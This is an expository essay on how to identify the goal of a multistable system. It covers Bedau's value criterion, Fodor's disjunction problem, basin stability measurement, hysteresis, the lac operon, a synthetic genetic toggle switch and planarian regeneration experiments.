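Bedau argues that the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl isn't goal-directed because it is of no value to anything. If an animal's sense of balance depended on a marble-like object in a bowl-shaped organ, the object would obey the same physics, but its return would help the animal stay upright, and the organ would be part of a goal-directed system. The same is true when people use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is steady. In his sense, an outcome is good for something only if that thing has interests of its own, whatever others think of it, and the outcome promotes them. Water is good for a plant. The vortex in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but the water isn't good for it because it has no interests.

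This can give any of the four readings for a marble in a bowl with two hollows, even though the equation of motion stays the same. If an animal can balance only when its marble is in hollow B, then B is the goal and A is a failure. If the marble works a lamp that its owner wants on at night and off by day, one hollow is the goal at night and the other by day. If a tray only has to keep the marble from rolling off a table, either hollow will do, so the goal is "A or B". If the hollows are in a rock on an uninhabited planet, they serve nobody, so the marble has no goal. This explains why several careful descriptions of the motion failed to settle which state is the goal.

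The usual objection is that benefits can be accidental. The sound of a heartbeat sometimes leads a doctor to discover a disease in time, but hearts don't beat in order to be heard. Garson considers counting only usual benefits, and reports Ruth Millikan's answer that most sperm never fertilise anything, although fertilisation is plainly what they are for. A boulder that could have rolled into either of two valleys may also dam a stream by accident and give a village a pond. The villagers benefit, but that doesn't make the boulder's resting place its goal.

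One can exclude the boulder by requiring that past benefits help to explain why the system exists. Garson notes that Bedau has considered combining value with history in this way but has not fully endorsed it, because a trait's survival explains its presence whether or not survival is good. Bedau also treats value only as a necessary condition, and concedes that a suitable person's belief or intention may take the place of a real benefit. This concession matters a great deal for machines. A torpedo may do nobody any good and still have a target, because its builders meant it to hit something.

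### The frog that snaps at pellets

The frog that snaps at a fly also appears in theories of mental content, which try to explain what makes a brain state about one thing rather than another. A frog will snap at almost any small dark thing that moves past it, including a pellet flicked by an experimenter. Suppose a signal in its brain means whatever reliably causes it. Flies and pellets both cause the signal, so it means "fly or pellet", and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem* in the 1980s. In any theory of this kind, whatever causes an apparent error becomes part of the signal's meaning, so the response no longer counts as an error.

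The same argument works against the disjunctive reading of a goal. Having a goal means that things can go wrong, but if the goal is "A or B" merely because the system reliably ends at one or the other, reaching B can never be an error. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) treats normativity, the possibility of doing something correctly or incorrectly, as one of two key features of goal-directed activity. A "goal" that includes every possible ending lacks most of that feature.

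A system with the goal "A or B" can still fail, though in fewer ways. A cart with that goal fails if a wall stops it at 0.4, and a guest who would be equally glad of tea or coffee fails to get what she wants if the kettle is broken. Her goal is sound even though it contains "or". The fault Fodor identified is building a disjunction by listing whatever happens. A disjunctive goal needs some reason for including A besides the fact that the system sometimes ends there. For the tray, the reason is that both hollows keep the marble off the floor.

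#### Replies from selection history

Many philosophers look to a thing's history to decide which of its possible end states is the goal. On the selection-history view, as Garson explains it, a thing's function is the effect that helped earlier things of its kind persist or reproduce. Frogs snap because snapping brought their ancestors flies, which fed them. Pellets provided no food, so catching a fly is success and catching a pellet is failure, even for a laboratory frog that catches only pellets. On this view, a brain state that misrepresents a pellet as a fly is a sign that fails to perform its function.

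For a bistable organism, the goal would then be the attractor that helped its ancestors reproduce. If settling at B helped them leave more offspring and settling at A did not, B is the only goal. If A helped in dry years and B in wet ones, the organism has two goals, one for each condition.

Fodor did not accept this solution. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly, so snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things brought the same benefits. Selection could not have favored one tendency over the other. Defenders answer that the flies helped because they were food, not because they were dark. But this suggests that the goal is food, and defenders still disagree about whether the frog's signal means a fly, food, or something small and dark. The problem is less serious for A and B, because they are different states, not two descriptions of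 one state. If no ancestor ever settled at A, settling there helped none of them, and history gives no reason to include A in the goal.

The word "persist" raises a problem more specific to attractors. Garson mentions a stick in a stream that stays pinned against a rock because of the backwash it creates. This fits the selection-history formula, although nobody thinks the stick is there for the sake of the backwash. Any stable state that helps to maintain itself could qualify in the same way. The account therefore has to require reproduction and competition between variants, or add that the effect must be good for something, as Bedau would. If it requires reproduction, a newly invented machine has no goals of its own, and any goals must come from its inventor.

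#### Replies from present function

Other philosophers base a trait's function on what it does now. Garson explains that, on one version, a trait has a function if it improves the organism's chances of survival in its natural habitat. Flies nourish a frog today and pellets don't, so we can still call swallowing a pellet a mistake without knowing anything about the frog's ancestors. But if the natural habitat were wherever the frog happens to be, swallowing pellets would count as a success in a laboratory that rewarded frogs for it. If it means the habitat in which frogs flourished in the past, the account again depends on history.

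Robert Cummins avoids this by making functions relative to an explanation. On his view, a part's function is its contribution to whichever capacity of the larger system an investigator wants to understand. An electrical switch needs both of its states to record a choice, but only "on" contributes to lighting the room. Which state matters therefore depends on the capacity being explained. This is acceptable for explaining how a switch works, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the switch has gone wrong.

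The selection-history view and the survival view give the same goal for the frog in its pond, but they can give different goals when circumstances change. If a system's ancestors gained only from reaching state A, and the system today gains only from reaching state B, the goal is A on the selection-history view and B on the survival view.

### Fields, representations and actions

More recent accounts try to explain how a system can be plastic and persistent. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, attribute both properties to a *field*, a large structure that surrounds a smaller object and guides it wherever it wanders. The sound of a ship forms such a field around a torpedo. The object is persistent because the field still surrounds it when it strays and can redirect it, and plastic because it can start anywhere in the field.

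If the landscape is treated as the field, field theory suggests that the two valleys are separate goals, because the slope at each point leads to only one of them. But a field doesn't always determine the end state. In another of McShea and Babcock's examples, a dung beetle rolls a ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, so that other beetles won't steal it, and uses the Milky Way to keep its direction. Many directions would get it away from thieves, but once it sets off, it corrects every departure from the line it has taken. Its goal is therefore disjunctive until it leaves, when it becomes specific. The Milky Way helps the beetle keep to its line, but something else must explain why it chose that line.

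Okasha doubts that saying a system has a goal always states a fact. Processes said to be goal-directed include a tadpole growing into a frog, a salmon finding its home stream and an engine holding its speed, and understanding how one of them works does not help us understand the others. People also tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. These processes may have in common only that they remind us of someone pursuing an aim. He argues that no version of Nagel's approach has managed to exclude the marble, identify a unique goal and allow for failure, because the same behaviour is compatible with many different goals. If there is a real common feature, he thinks it is most likely an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to bring it about.

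The cart measures x and computes a speed, without comparing anything to a stored destination. On Okasha's most promising account it would therefore have no goal, while a robot with the instruction "go to +1" in its memory would have one. Clever behaviour alone doesn't show that a system has such an instruction. Portia spiders, for example, detour around obstacles to reach their prey and appear to plan the route, but experiments indicate that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

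The crossing and the wall did not settle whether a system on the left has the goal A or no goal. Okasha takes a test from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson that bears on this question. A rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to stop valuing that food. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson counts the pressing as a habit and not as goal-directed action. One could similarly make A harmful to the system and see whether it still goes there. The cart would drive to A as before. This is some evidence for the no-goal reading, though not much, since the cart never valued A and the experiment can't take that value away. Dickinson is also testing for something more demanding than Nagel was, behaviour that comes from states resembling beliefs and desires. Okasha finds part of the test too strict even for that, and expects that some element of judgement will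 always remain.

In evolutionary biology, Okasha defends talk of an organism's goals as a useful device, provided that the organism has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits all serve one overall aim. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke lacks this unity. It forages like other ants, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, so climbing serves the fluke, while foraging serves the ant. Someone who watched only the movements might conclude instead that the ant has one goal by day and another at night. A body that moves reliably to two incompatible end states may therefore be pursuing the separate goals of two organisms.

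Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require a goal-directed system to initiate an act in relation to a goal, to compensate for disturbances or change its strategy during the act, and to finish in a way that makes sense given the result. It may recognise success and move on, persist because it hasn't succeeded, or give up for a coherent reason. The cart compensates for disturbances, but it doesn't initiate or finish an act in this sense. It slows down near +1 because the formula gives a small speed there, and nothing in it registers an arrival.

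Barandiaran and Rama locate error in a lack of coordination between or within the branches of an agent's goals. They illustrate this with a mistake that infants make. An adult repeatedly hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it there each time. Then the adult hides the toy at place B in full view, and the infant reaches for A again. The reach is well aimed, and the infant has ended at A many times before, so we couldn't tell from a list of its usual end states that this one is wrong. On Barandiaran and Rama's account, the reach is a mistake because it no longer fits with getting the toy.

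## Does the attractor with the largest basin count as the goal?

If a system released from many random states ended at B nine times in ten, most people would probably call B its goal and blame the other runs on bad luck. This suggests a simple rule that the goal of a multistable system is the attractor with the largest basin. Anyone who can simulate the system can apply the rule without knowing who built it, what its ancestors did or whom it benefits. But the rule requires a way to measure basins, and the result depends on more than the system itself.

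### Measuring a basin

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed basin stability because the usual test, the slope of the equation at the rest point, covers only a state's immediate surroundings. They imagine a marble on a curved track immersed in honey. The curvature at the bottom of a dip determines how fast the marble returns after a nudge, but not how far away the next hilltop is.

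To measure basin stability, one first states a probability distribution for where a disturbance leaves the system. The basin stability S of an attractor is the share of this distribution that lies in its basin. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, take the distribution to express what we know about which disturbances are likely. They give the procedure in four steps:

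1. Draw N starting states at random from the distribution.
2. Simulate the system from each one until it is clear where it ends.
3. Count the number M of runs that end at the attractor.
4. Take M/N as the estimate of S.

The standard error of the estimate is √(S(1 − S)/N), which is largest at S = 0.5, so with 500 runs it is at most 0.022. The formula doesn't depend on the number of variables. For a given S, 500 runs give the same precision for a power grid with hundreds of variables as for a single number x, though each run of the grid takes longer. Small basins need more runs to reach the same relative error, which is about 1/√(NS). If a basin holds 1% of the distribution, it takes 10,000 runs to estimate its size to within a tenth of its value.

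### How the choice of disturbances changes the answer

The two basins of dx/dt = x − x³ are fixed and meet at 0, but their measured sizes depend on how one samples the starting points.

| Distribution of starts | S of +1 | S of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x uniform from −3 to 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x uniform from −1 to 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x uniform from −3 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| eˣ uniform, with x from −3 to 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

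If the system is at +1, an observer who pushes it by up to 2 in either direction covers the range from −1 to 3 and finds a basin stability of 0.75 for +1. If it is at −1, the same pushes cover the range from −3 to 1 and give a basin stability of 0.75 for −1. Menck and colleagues treat the chance of arriving at a state and the chance of returning to it as almost equivalent. Here the two differ, and the chance of return favours whichever attractor the system already occupies.

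The last row shows the effect of changing coordinates. Suppose x is the logarithm of a concentration y, so that y = eˣ. The range from x = −3 to x = 3 then becomes y = 0.05 to y = 20.1, and the boundary is at y = 1. Most of the range of y lies above the boundary, so if starting states are spread evenly over y, nearly all of them end at x = +1. The states and their trajectories are the same as in the first row. If the real odds of each disturbance were known, S would be the same on both scales. S differs between the scales when the odds are unknown and a uniform distribution is assumed instead, because a distribution that is uniform in x is not uniform in y.

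Power grids present this problem in practice. The laws of electric circuits allow only certain combinations of voltages and currents, so one can't change a variable at random and start the simulation there. Büttner, Kurths and Hellmann (2022), in *Ambient Forcing*, instead push the grid in a random direction while keeping it within the allowed states. They acknowledge that the resulting distribution of starting states depends on both the set of allowed states and the variables used to describe the grid.

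### Forests and synchronised networks

Menck and colleagues illustrate their measure with a simple model of the Amazon, in which trees take up water from the soil and release it to the air, where it falls again as rain. Forest can therefore survive in a fairly dry region if there is already enough of it. If C is the share of land under forest, r the growth rate and m the death rate, the model is

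dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − mC above a critical cover, and dC/dt = −mC below it.

With r = 1 and m = 0.2, the forest settles at C = 0.8, where the slope is m − r = −0.8. The other attractor is treeless savanna at C = 0. A drier climate raises the critical cover. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the forest's basin stability falls from 0.8 to 0.3 for starts spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the slope stays at −0.8. Someone who checked only how fast the forest recovers from small losses would see no change, although moderate felling could now destroy it.

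The two basins are equally large at a critical cover of 0.5. Under the largest-basin rule, the goal would change from forest to savanna at this point, even though the forest still settles at 0.8 and recovers at the same speed. Menck and colleagues treat the present state, the forest, as the desirable one without considering the size of its basin.

Basin volume also doesn't measure how close a state is to the edge of its basin. At a critical cover of 0.79, the forest's basin stability is still 0.21, because its basin includes all the states with more tree cover than that. Yet a loss of slightly more than 0.01 tips the forest into savanna. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) proposes measuring the weakest push that takes a system out of its basin, which in this case is about 0.01.

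Menck and colleagues also studied synchrony in networks of 100 chaotic oscillators. A power grid needs synchrony because all its components have to run at the same frequency. A network version of the slope test predicts that synchrony becomes easier to maintain as the connections become more random, but real power grids and nerve networks are much more regular than this suggests. In the simulations, the basin stability of synchrony fell exponentially as the connections became more random. Menck and colleagues conjecture that real networks are a compromise between stability as measured by the slope test and basin stability.

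In these simulations, the variables either synchronized or grew without limit. In any network where fewer than half of the starting states led to synchrony, runaway growth would have the larger basin, but nobody would call it the network's purpose.

### Rings of oscillators and basins with tentacles

Systems with many attractors can have basins of very different sizes. Imagine a ring of n clocks, each with one hand, in which each hand turns towards the hands of its two neighbours. If θᵢ is the angle of hand i, the rule is

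dθᵢ/dt = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ).

The hands can come to rest all pointing the same way. They can also settle into a twisted pattern, in which each hand is ahead of the previous one by the same angle and the angles add up to q full turns around the ring. The number q, called the *winding number*, is negative if the twist runs the other way. A pattern is stable when |q| is less than n/4, so a ring of 83 clocks has 41 attractors, from q = −20 to q = 20.

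In 2006 Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan started such rings from random positions and found basin sizes proportional to exp(−kq²), a bell curve centred on the untwisted pattern. Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod later calculated how far each pattern lies from the boundary of its basin, treated the basin as a cube of corresponding size, and obtained a different law, exp(−4|q|).

Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, traced the disagreement to the cubes. For each attractor of an 83-clock ring, they measured how far they could move in 1,000 random directions before first leaving its basin. They also measured the distances from the attractor to the random starting points that led to it. The two sets of distances hardly overlapped, because nearly all of the basin lay beyond the point of first exit. Cubes based on the exit distances would together fill no more than 10⁻³⁴ of the state space.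 Zhang and Strogatz compare each basin to an octopus, with a compact head around the attractor and long tentacles that contain almost all of its volume. A straight line from the attractor leaves the basin and later re-enters it through a tentacle.

They expect such shapes in many systems with a large number of variables, based on a counting argument. If every basin fit into a cube half as wide as the state space, filling an 83-dimensional space would take at least 2⁸³ basins, or about 10²⁵. The ring has only 41, so at least some of its basins must extend across most of the state space in some direction.

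*The size of the sync basin resolved* (Groisman, De Vita and colleagues, 2025) explains where the bell curve comes from. The winding number is the sum of the angles between neighbours, divided by a full turn. From a random start, it stops changing after a time proportional to log n, before clocks far apart on the ring have influenced each other. It is therefore a sum of many nearly independent random amounts, and such sums follow a bell curve. The ring's final winding number depends by chance on where the ring started, and no part of the ring measures or corrects it.

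In *The tentacles landscape*, Groisman (2026) proved the octopus picture for a related family of rings, in which the pull between neighbours grows with the angle between their hands until the hands point in opposite directions. In these rings the winding number never changes, except from a set of starting states with probability zero. For large n, the basin of pattern q fills a share √(6/(πn)) · exp(−6q²/n) of the state space. With 100 clocks, this gives the following shares.

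| Winding number | Share of random starts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8% |
| 1 or −1 | 13.0% each |
| 5 or −5 | 3.1% each |
| 10 or −10 | 0.03% each |

The untwisted pattern has the largest basin, but only 14% of random starts end there, and with 10,000 clocks only 1.4% do. The largest basin can therefore be too small for a system to reach its supposed goal reliably.

Because of the shape of these basins, the size of a push also doesn't reliably predict its effect. The smallest push from the untwisted pattern to the boundary turns two neighbouring hands a quarter turn in opposite directions, so that they point opposite ways. Combining the two angles by Pythagoras's rule gives this push a length of π/√2, or about 2.2 radians, for any number of clocks. With 10,000 clocks, a push in a random direction first leaves the basin at a distance of roughly 50 radians, and a typical starting point within the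 basin is about 181 radians from the untwisted pattern.

Not every system with many variables has such basins. *Rare but stable* (2026) compares the ring with a model in which each unit responds to the average of all the others. The paper found no tentacles in that model, and the basin it tested did not extend beyond its compact core. It attributes the ring's tentacles to local connections, which allow a distant state to settle through many small rearrangements.

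### When sampling goes wrong

The second step of the procedure, simulating each run to its end, can introduce errors that the standard error does not cover. Groisman cites work by Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani on computer models of packed soft spheres, in which standard methods assigned many starting points to the wrong basin and made smooth basins look fractal.

Schultz and colleagues tested the procedure on two systems with complicated basins. The first, a pendulum with friction and a rhythmic driving force, has a fractal basin boundary. When they rounded the numbers more coarsely, some runs ended at a different attractor. But the estimates of S from 1,000 starts mostly stayed within one standard error, so the errors largely cancelled out.

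The other system had three *intermingled* basins, meaning that any region containing a share of one basin also contains a share of the other two. The estimates varied by up to 50% with the precision of the calculation. They became reliable only for starting points close to an attractor, where that attractor's basin fills nearly all of the space. Even there, a few starting points lead elsewhere, so these are attractors by Milnor's definition but not by one that requires every nearby starting point to return. Schultz and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation at lower precision. If the estimate changes by less than its standard error, rounding is not a serious problem.

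### What happens on the way, and how long it takes

Basin stability depends only on where a run ends. In *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (2015), Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues illustrate this drawback with a penguin skiing down a mountain. The penguin may fall off a cliff and still reach the finish, and this run counts as a success under basin stability. They define *survivability* as the share of starting states from which the system stays within a desirable region for a given time. In a model of the Earth's carbon cycle, some trajectories pass through a desert state, with almost no carbon on land, before they recover. Human civilisation would not survive that state, so these runs count towards basin stability but not towards survivability.

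One has to choose the desirable region before measuring survivability. The penguin may also end up in a valley away from the finish, which Hellmann and colleagues say might or might not be acceptable. The single-goal reading applies if only the finish is acceptable, and the disjunctive reading applies if the valley is acceptable too.

*Bounding the first exit from the basin* (Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2017) adds a time limit. It defines *finite-time basin stability* as the probability that a disturbed system returns close to its attractor within a time T. For dx/dt = x − x³ with starts spread evenly from −3 to 3, 40% of starts come within 0.1 of +1 in one unit of time and 48% in three units. Without a limit, the figure is 50%. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) develops a way to restrict both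 the route and the return time.

The time limit matters when disturbances keep coming. If they are far enough apart for the system to recover fully, its chance of staying in the basin through n of them is about Sⁿ. With S = 0.99, that chance falls to about 37% after 100 disturbances. If they come faster, even a system with S = 1 can leave the basin. Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues simulated a pendulum that no single push from rest could knock out of its basin, but a rapid series of pushes did. Similarly, two quick pushes of 0.6 carry x from +1 across the boundary at 0.

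### Large basins that are nobody's goal

Engineers who use basin stability choose the goal first. *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (Brzeski, Lazarek and colleagues, 2016) studies devices such as a pendulum that absorbs the vibrations of a larger structure. Such an absorber can have several stable motions, but only one reduces the vibrations effectively, and others may make them worse. The designer specifies the wanted motion, samples starting states only from those the device could really be in, and checks that nearly all of them lead to that motion. The other attractors count as a risk of failure. If the wanted motion had the smaller basin, the designer would change the device and keep the goal.

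Broken machines are the most familiar problem for the largest-basin rule. If you rearranged the parts of a car at random, it would almost certainly not run, and it would not repair itself. Over a wide enough range of disturbances, being broken has a far larger basin than working, and being dead has a far larger basin than being alive. One could restrict the range to ordinary wear and small accidents, from which a working car or a living body often recovers, but then the answer depends on which disturbances count as ordinary.

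A defender of the rule has a better reply, which is that basins could be compared only after allowing for the size of their targets. "Broken" covers an enormous number of end states, and its basin is large mainly because the target is. If 99% of all arrangements of the parts are broken and 99.9% of starts end in one of them, the basin is hardly larger than the target set. By Flint's ratio of target set to basin, the system does almost no optimizing towards being broken.

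This excludes the scrambled car but not every unwanted end state. A pendulum clock may have two attractors, ticking and hanging still. If the pendulum's swing is too small to work the mechanism, it dies away, and the pendulum comes to rest at a single point. When most disturbances leave too small a swing, stopping has the larger basin, but the clock's purpose is still to tick. Hellmann and colleagues give a clearer counterexample, a network of 16 model neurons. After a long irregular phase, the network always ended with all its neurons firing together, whatever its starting state. Synchrony therefore has a basin stability of 1, but in this model it represents an epileptic seizure, and the useful behaviour is the irregular activity before it.

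A goal can also have a small basin by design. A padlock with four ten-digit dials opens at only one of its 10,000 settings. Its purpose is to open for its owner and stay shut for everyone else, so a larger basin for the open state would make it a worse lock.

Basin size cannot decide between the single-goal and disjunctive readings. The basin stability of "A or B" is the sum of those of A and B, so if combinations of attractors count as candidates, the largest basin always belongs to the combination that includes every attractor. That is the trivial goal of ending up anywhere at all. Allowing only single attractors as candidates excludes the disjunctive reading by assumption, whatever the basin sizes are.

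### What basin size does predict

The best argument for the rule concerns systems that nobody designed and that benefit nobody. A marble on a rock with two hollows has no intentions, interests or selection history that could determine its goal. If "goal" means anything here, it means the state that the system reliably moves to, and basin stability measures that reliability for a stated range of starting points. If the starting point is unknown, the best guess is that the system will end up in the state with the largest basin. Researchers use similar reasoning to predict which of many solutions a neural network will reach in training.

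A bet of this kind is sometimes better placed on a group of states than on a single one. In Groisman's ring of 100 clocks, a bet on the untwisted pattern wins 14% of the time. A bet on any winding number from −5 to 5 wins about 94%, although it covers only 11 of the 99 stable patterns. Calling these 11 patterns the ring's goal would describe its behaviour fairly well, but the bettor chose the limits of −5 and 5, and a bet on −6 to 6 would win slightly more often.

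A large basin can also be evidence that a state is the goal, even if something else makes it the goal, because engineers enlarge the basins of the states they want. Brzeski and colleagues found that a vibration absorber had a 97% probability of settling into one kind of motion when the driving frequency was anywhere between 1.8 and 2.0 times a reference frequency, and a 100% probability between 1.95 and 2.05. A designer who wanted that motion would set the driving frequency close to twice the reference frequency. If an unfamiliar device returns to one precise state after almost any disturbance, and small changes to its parts would prevent this, it is reasonable to suspect that someone wanted that state. A heap of scrap also has a large basin, but that isn't evidence of a goal because the basin doesn't depend on careful adjustment.

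The forecast is useful only to someone who doesn't know where the system started. If one of Groisman's rings starts with winding number 10 and nothing disturbs it, it will end with winding number 10, even though the basin for that number contains only 0.03% of the starting states.

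## Switches with memory: hysteresis and goals that depend on history

A temporary change in a system's surroundings can also determine where it ends up, because some systems stay in their new state after the surroundings change back. This is called hysteresis, and it is a problem for defining a goal as the state a system reliably returns to. Two systems built the same way, in the same conditions, can return to different states because of something that happened to them long ago.

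### The loop in one equation

Add a constant h to the equation used so far:

dx/dt = h + x − x³.

The variable h stands for an adjustable outside condition, such as a sideways push on Rothman's buckled beam. The system rests where h = x³ − x. The curve x³ − x rises to a peak of 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, at x ≈ −0.58, falls to about −0.385 at x ≈ 0.58, and then rises again. The system therefore has three rest points when h is between −0.385 and 0.385, and the middle one is unstable. Outside that range it has only one, which is stable.

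Suppose h rises slowly from −0.5 to 0.5 and then falls slowly back.

| h | x while h rises | x while h falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| −0.2 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

As h rises, x follows the lower state, which rises towards −0.58. At h = 0.385 the lower state meets the unstable point and both vanish, so x jumps from −0.58 to 1.15, the only rest point left. Turning h back to 0.3 doesn't reverse the jump, because the upper state exists there too. The system stays in the upper state until h falls to −0.385, when x drops from 0.58 to −1.15. For any h between −0.385 and 0.385, the system can rest in either state, and which one it is in depends on its history. Some lakes go through a similar loop as nutrients build up and decline again.

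The basin boundary moves closer to the lower state as h increases. The distance between them is 1 at h = 0, 0.67 at h = 0.2, and 0.11 at h = 0.38. A push that was too small to tip the system earlier can therefore tip it before h reaches the jumping point.

A change in conditions has to be long enough, as well as large enough, to have a lasting effect. If h goes from 0 to 0.395 and stays there, x takes about 23 units of time to get from −1 to +1, and it spends most of that time near −0.58, where the lower state used to be. If h returns to 0 after only 10 units, x goes back to −1.

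### A switch for using milk sugar

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has a group of genes, the *lac* operon, for taking up and digesting lactose. One gene makes a permease, a protein that carries lactose and similar molecules into the cell. A repressor protein keeps the operon nearly inactive until a molecule called an inducer disables the repressor. Experimenters often use TMG as the inducer. It resembles lactose closely enough for the permease to carry it in, but the cell can't digest it. Once some TMG is inside, the cell makes more permease, which brings in more TMG.

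Novick and Weiner titled their 1957 paper on this result *Enzyme Induction as an All-or-None Phenomenon*. They also introduced the idea of a "maintenance" concentration of inducer, which *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network* explains. At this concentration, a cell that already has permease gathers enough TMG to stay on, while a cell without permease gathers almost none and stays off. This can happen even when the two cells have the same genes and are in the same broth.

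Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues measured the loop in single cells in *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli* (2004). They gave the bacteria a gene for a green fluorescent protein that switches on together with the operon. They prepared one stock of cells that were fully on and another fully off, and grew samples of each for 20 hours at various levels of TMG. Without glucose, cells that were initially off switched on only above 30 micromolar TMG (millionths of a mole per litre), while cells that were initially on switched off only below 3 micromolar. Cells that were on glowed more than a hundred times as brightly as cells that were off, and hardly any had a brightness in between. Near either threshold, random fluctuations made some cells switch and not others. The average brightness of a whole culture would have risen smoothly and hidden the jump in individual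 cells.

Ozbudak and colleagues also removed the hysteresis. They added extra copies of the DNA site to which the repressor binds, so that less repressor was free to act on the operon. In ordinary cells the operon is about 170 times as active with no repression as with full repression. With about 4 extra copies per cell this ratio fell to 50, and the cells still jumped between states. With about 25 copies it fell to 5, and the brightness of each cell rose gradually with TMG. Their model had predicted that the hysteresis would disappear below a ratio of 9. Cells below that ratio still have the feedback loop, but they have only one stable state at each level of TMG, and so only one candidate for the goal.

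It is less clear that the switch has memory when the sugar is lactose itself. According to *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli on lactose* (2007), early studies found two stable states with TMG and with lactose plus glucose, but not with lactose alone. More recent work with fluorescent cells found them only with TMG. The best-known natural example of a bistable switch may therefore be bistable mainly in the laboratory, which matters for any account that derives the bacterium's goals from its ancestors.

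### A switch that someone built

Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000), in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, set out to make a bistable circuit from ordinary parts. They used two genes, each of which makes a repressor that silences the other. If u and v are the amounts of the two repressors, a symmetrical version of their model reads

du/dt = α/(1 + v²) − u,  dv/dt = α/(1 + u²) − v.

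The first term in each equation is production, which the other repressor reduces, and the second is loss through breakdown and dilution. With α = 10, the stable states are (9.90, 0.10) and (0.10, 9.90), and (2, 2) is an unstable rest point. The line u = v is the basin boundary, so the repressor that starts at the higher level also ends at the higher level. With α below 2, only one stable state remains. The general model allows different production rates and exponents, and it can have two stable states only if at least one exponent is above 1.

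Gardner and colleagues built six versions of the switch, each with a fluorescent protein that shows which gene is active. They call the glowing state "high". Six hours with the chemical IPTG, which disables one repressor, put the switches in the high state. Five of the six were still high after five hours without it. Heat or a second chemical, depending on the version, then switched them all to low, and the five stayed low after that treatment ended. The sixth had returned to low as soon as the IPTG was gone, probably because one of its repressors was too weak for the strength of the gene it had to silence. In a longer test, Gardner and colleagues split one culture in two, gave one half IPTG for six hours, and then grew both halves in the same plain medium. The halves stayed in different states for the full 22 hours of observation.

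Short pulses did not switch the cells, just as they fail to cause a switch in the equation. The cells began to switch to high after three to four hours of IPTG and finished by six, because growth first had to dilute the old repressor. Heat switched them to low in 35 minutes or less. When Gardner and colleagues varied the IPTG dose, the cells switched to high at around 40 micromolar, and near that dose some cells in a culture had switched while others had not.

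The toggle's builders describe it as a memory unit, so we know that its purpose is to stay in the state that the last pulse selected. Neither state is the goal by itself, even though Gardner and colleagues suspect that the low state is the more stable of the two in the version they studied most. The goal can't be "high or low" either, because a switch that was set to high and flips to low by accident still satisfies that description but has lost the one bit it was supposed to keep. This amounts to a version of the several-goals reading in which a past event picks the goal and any later change without such an event is a failure.

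### Worms that look normal

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. Michael Levin's group at Tufts University has found that a drug can change which body the worms regrow. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues report that the change outlasts the drug and can be invisible until someone cuts the worm again.

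Durant and colleagues cut off the heads and tails of genetically identical *Dugesia japonica* worms and kept the middle pieces in octanol for two to three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions, and it washes out of the tissue within a day. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. Most of the others grew one head and one tail, and for years the group had counted such worms as unaffected. The group then cut these one-headed worms again in plain water, in some cases eight weeks later.

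| Worm before the cut | Treatment after the cut | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Octanol | 25% of nearly 600 grew two heads, 72% looked normal |
| Normal-looking, treated earlier | Water | 23% of 155 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, treated earlier | Octanol again | 24.5% of 439 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, treated earlier | Voltage drug | 1% of 100 grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Water | All 100 grew two heads |
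| Two-headed | Voltage drug | 34% of 102 grew one head |

Ordinary worms cut to this size in water don't grow two heads, so the normal-looking worms had changed, although their genes had not. Durant and colleagues call them *cryptic*. Two neighbouring pieces of one worm could turn out differently, so the outcome is determined separately in each piece.

By these numbers, the cryptic state is not an attractor if the disturbance is a cut. Ordinary and two-headed worms regrow as the same type, but a cryptic worm has only about a 75% chance of regrowing as cryptic and otherwise becomes permanently two-headed. If someone keeps one piece from each cryptic worm and cuts again after each regrowth, about 24% of the lines will still be cryptic after five rounds and about 6% after ten, and nearly all will eventually be two-headed.

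#### How the worm might store the change

Durant and colleagues looked for the difference in the cryptic worms' tails. Several genes that mark heads and tails were active in the usual places, and dividing stem cells were in their usual places too. In an ordinary worm, the cells at the head end are depolarised, meaning that the voltage across their membranes is weaker than in the tail. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that cryptic worms that went on to grow two heads had a second depolarised region at the tail.

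The voltage drug in the table tested whether this pattern is a cause. It blocks an ion pump and pushes the voltage the other way. A third of the treated two-headed worms then regenerated with one head, while every untreated control stayed two-headed. The one-headed worms were ordinary, not cryptic, and their line kept regenerating with one head through at least four more rounds of cutting.

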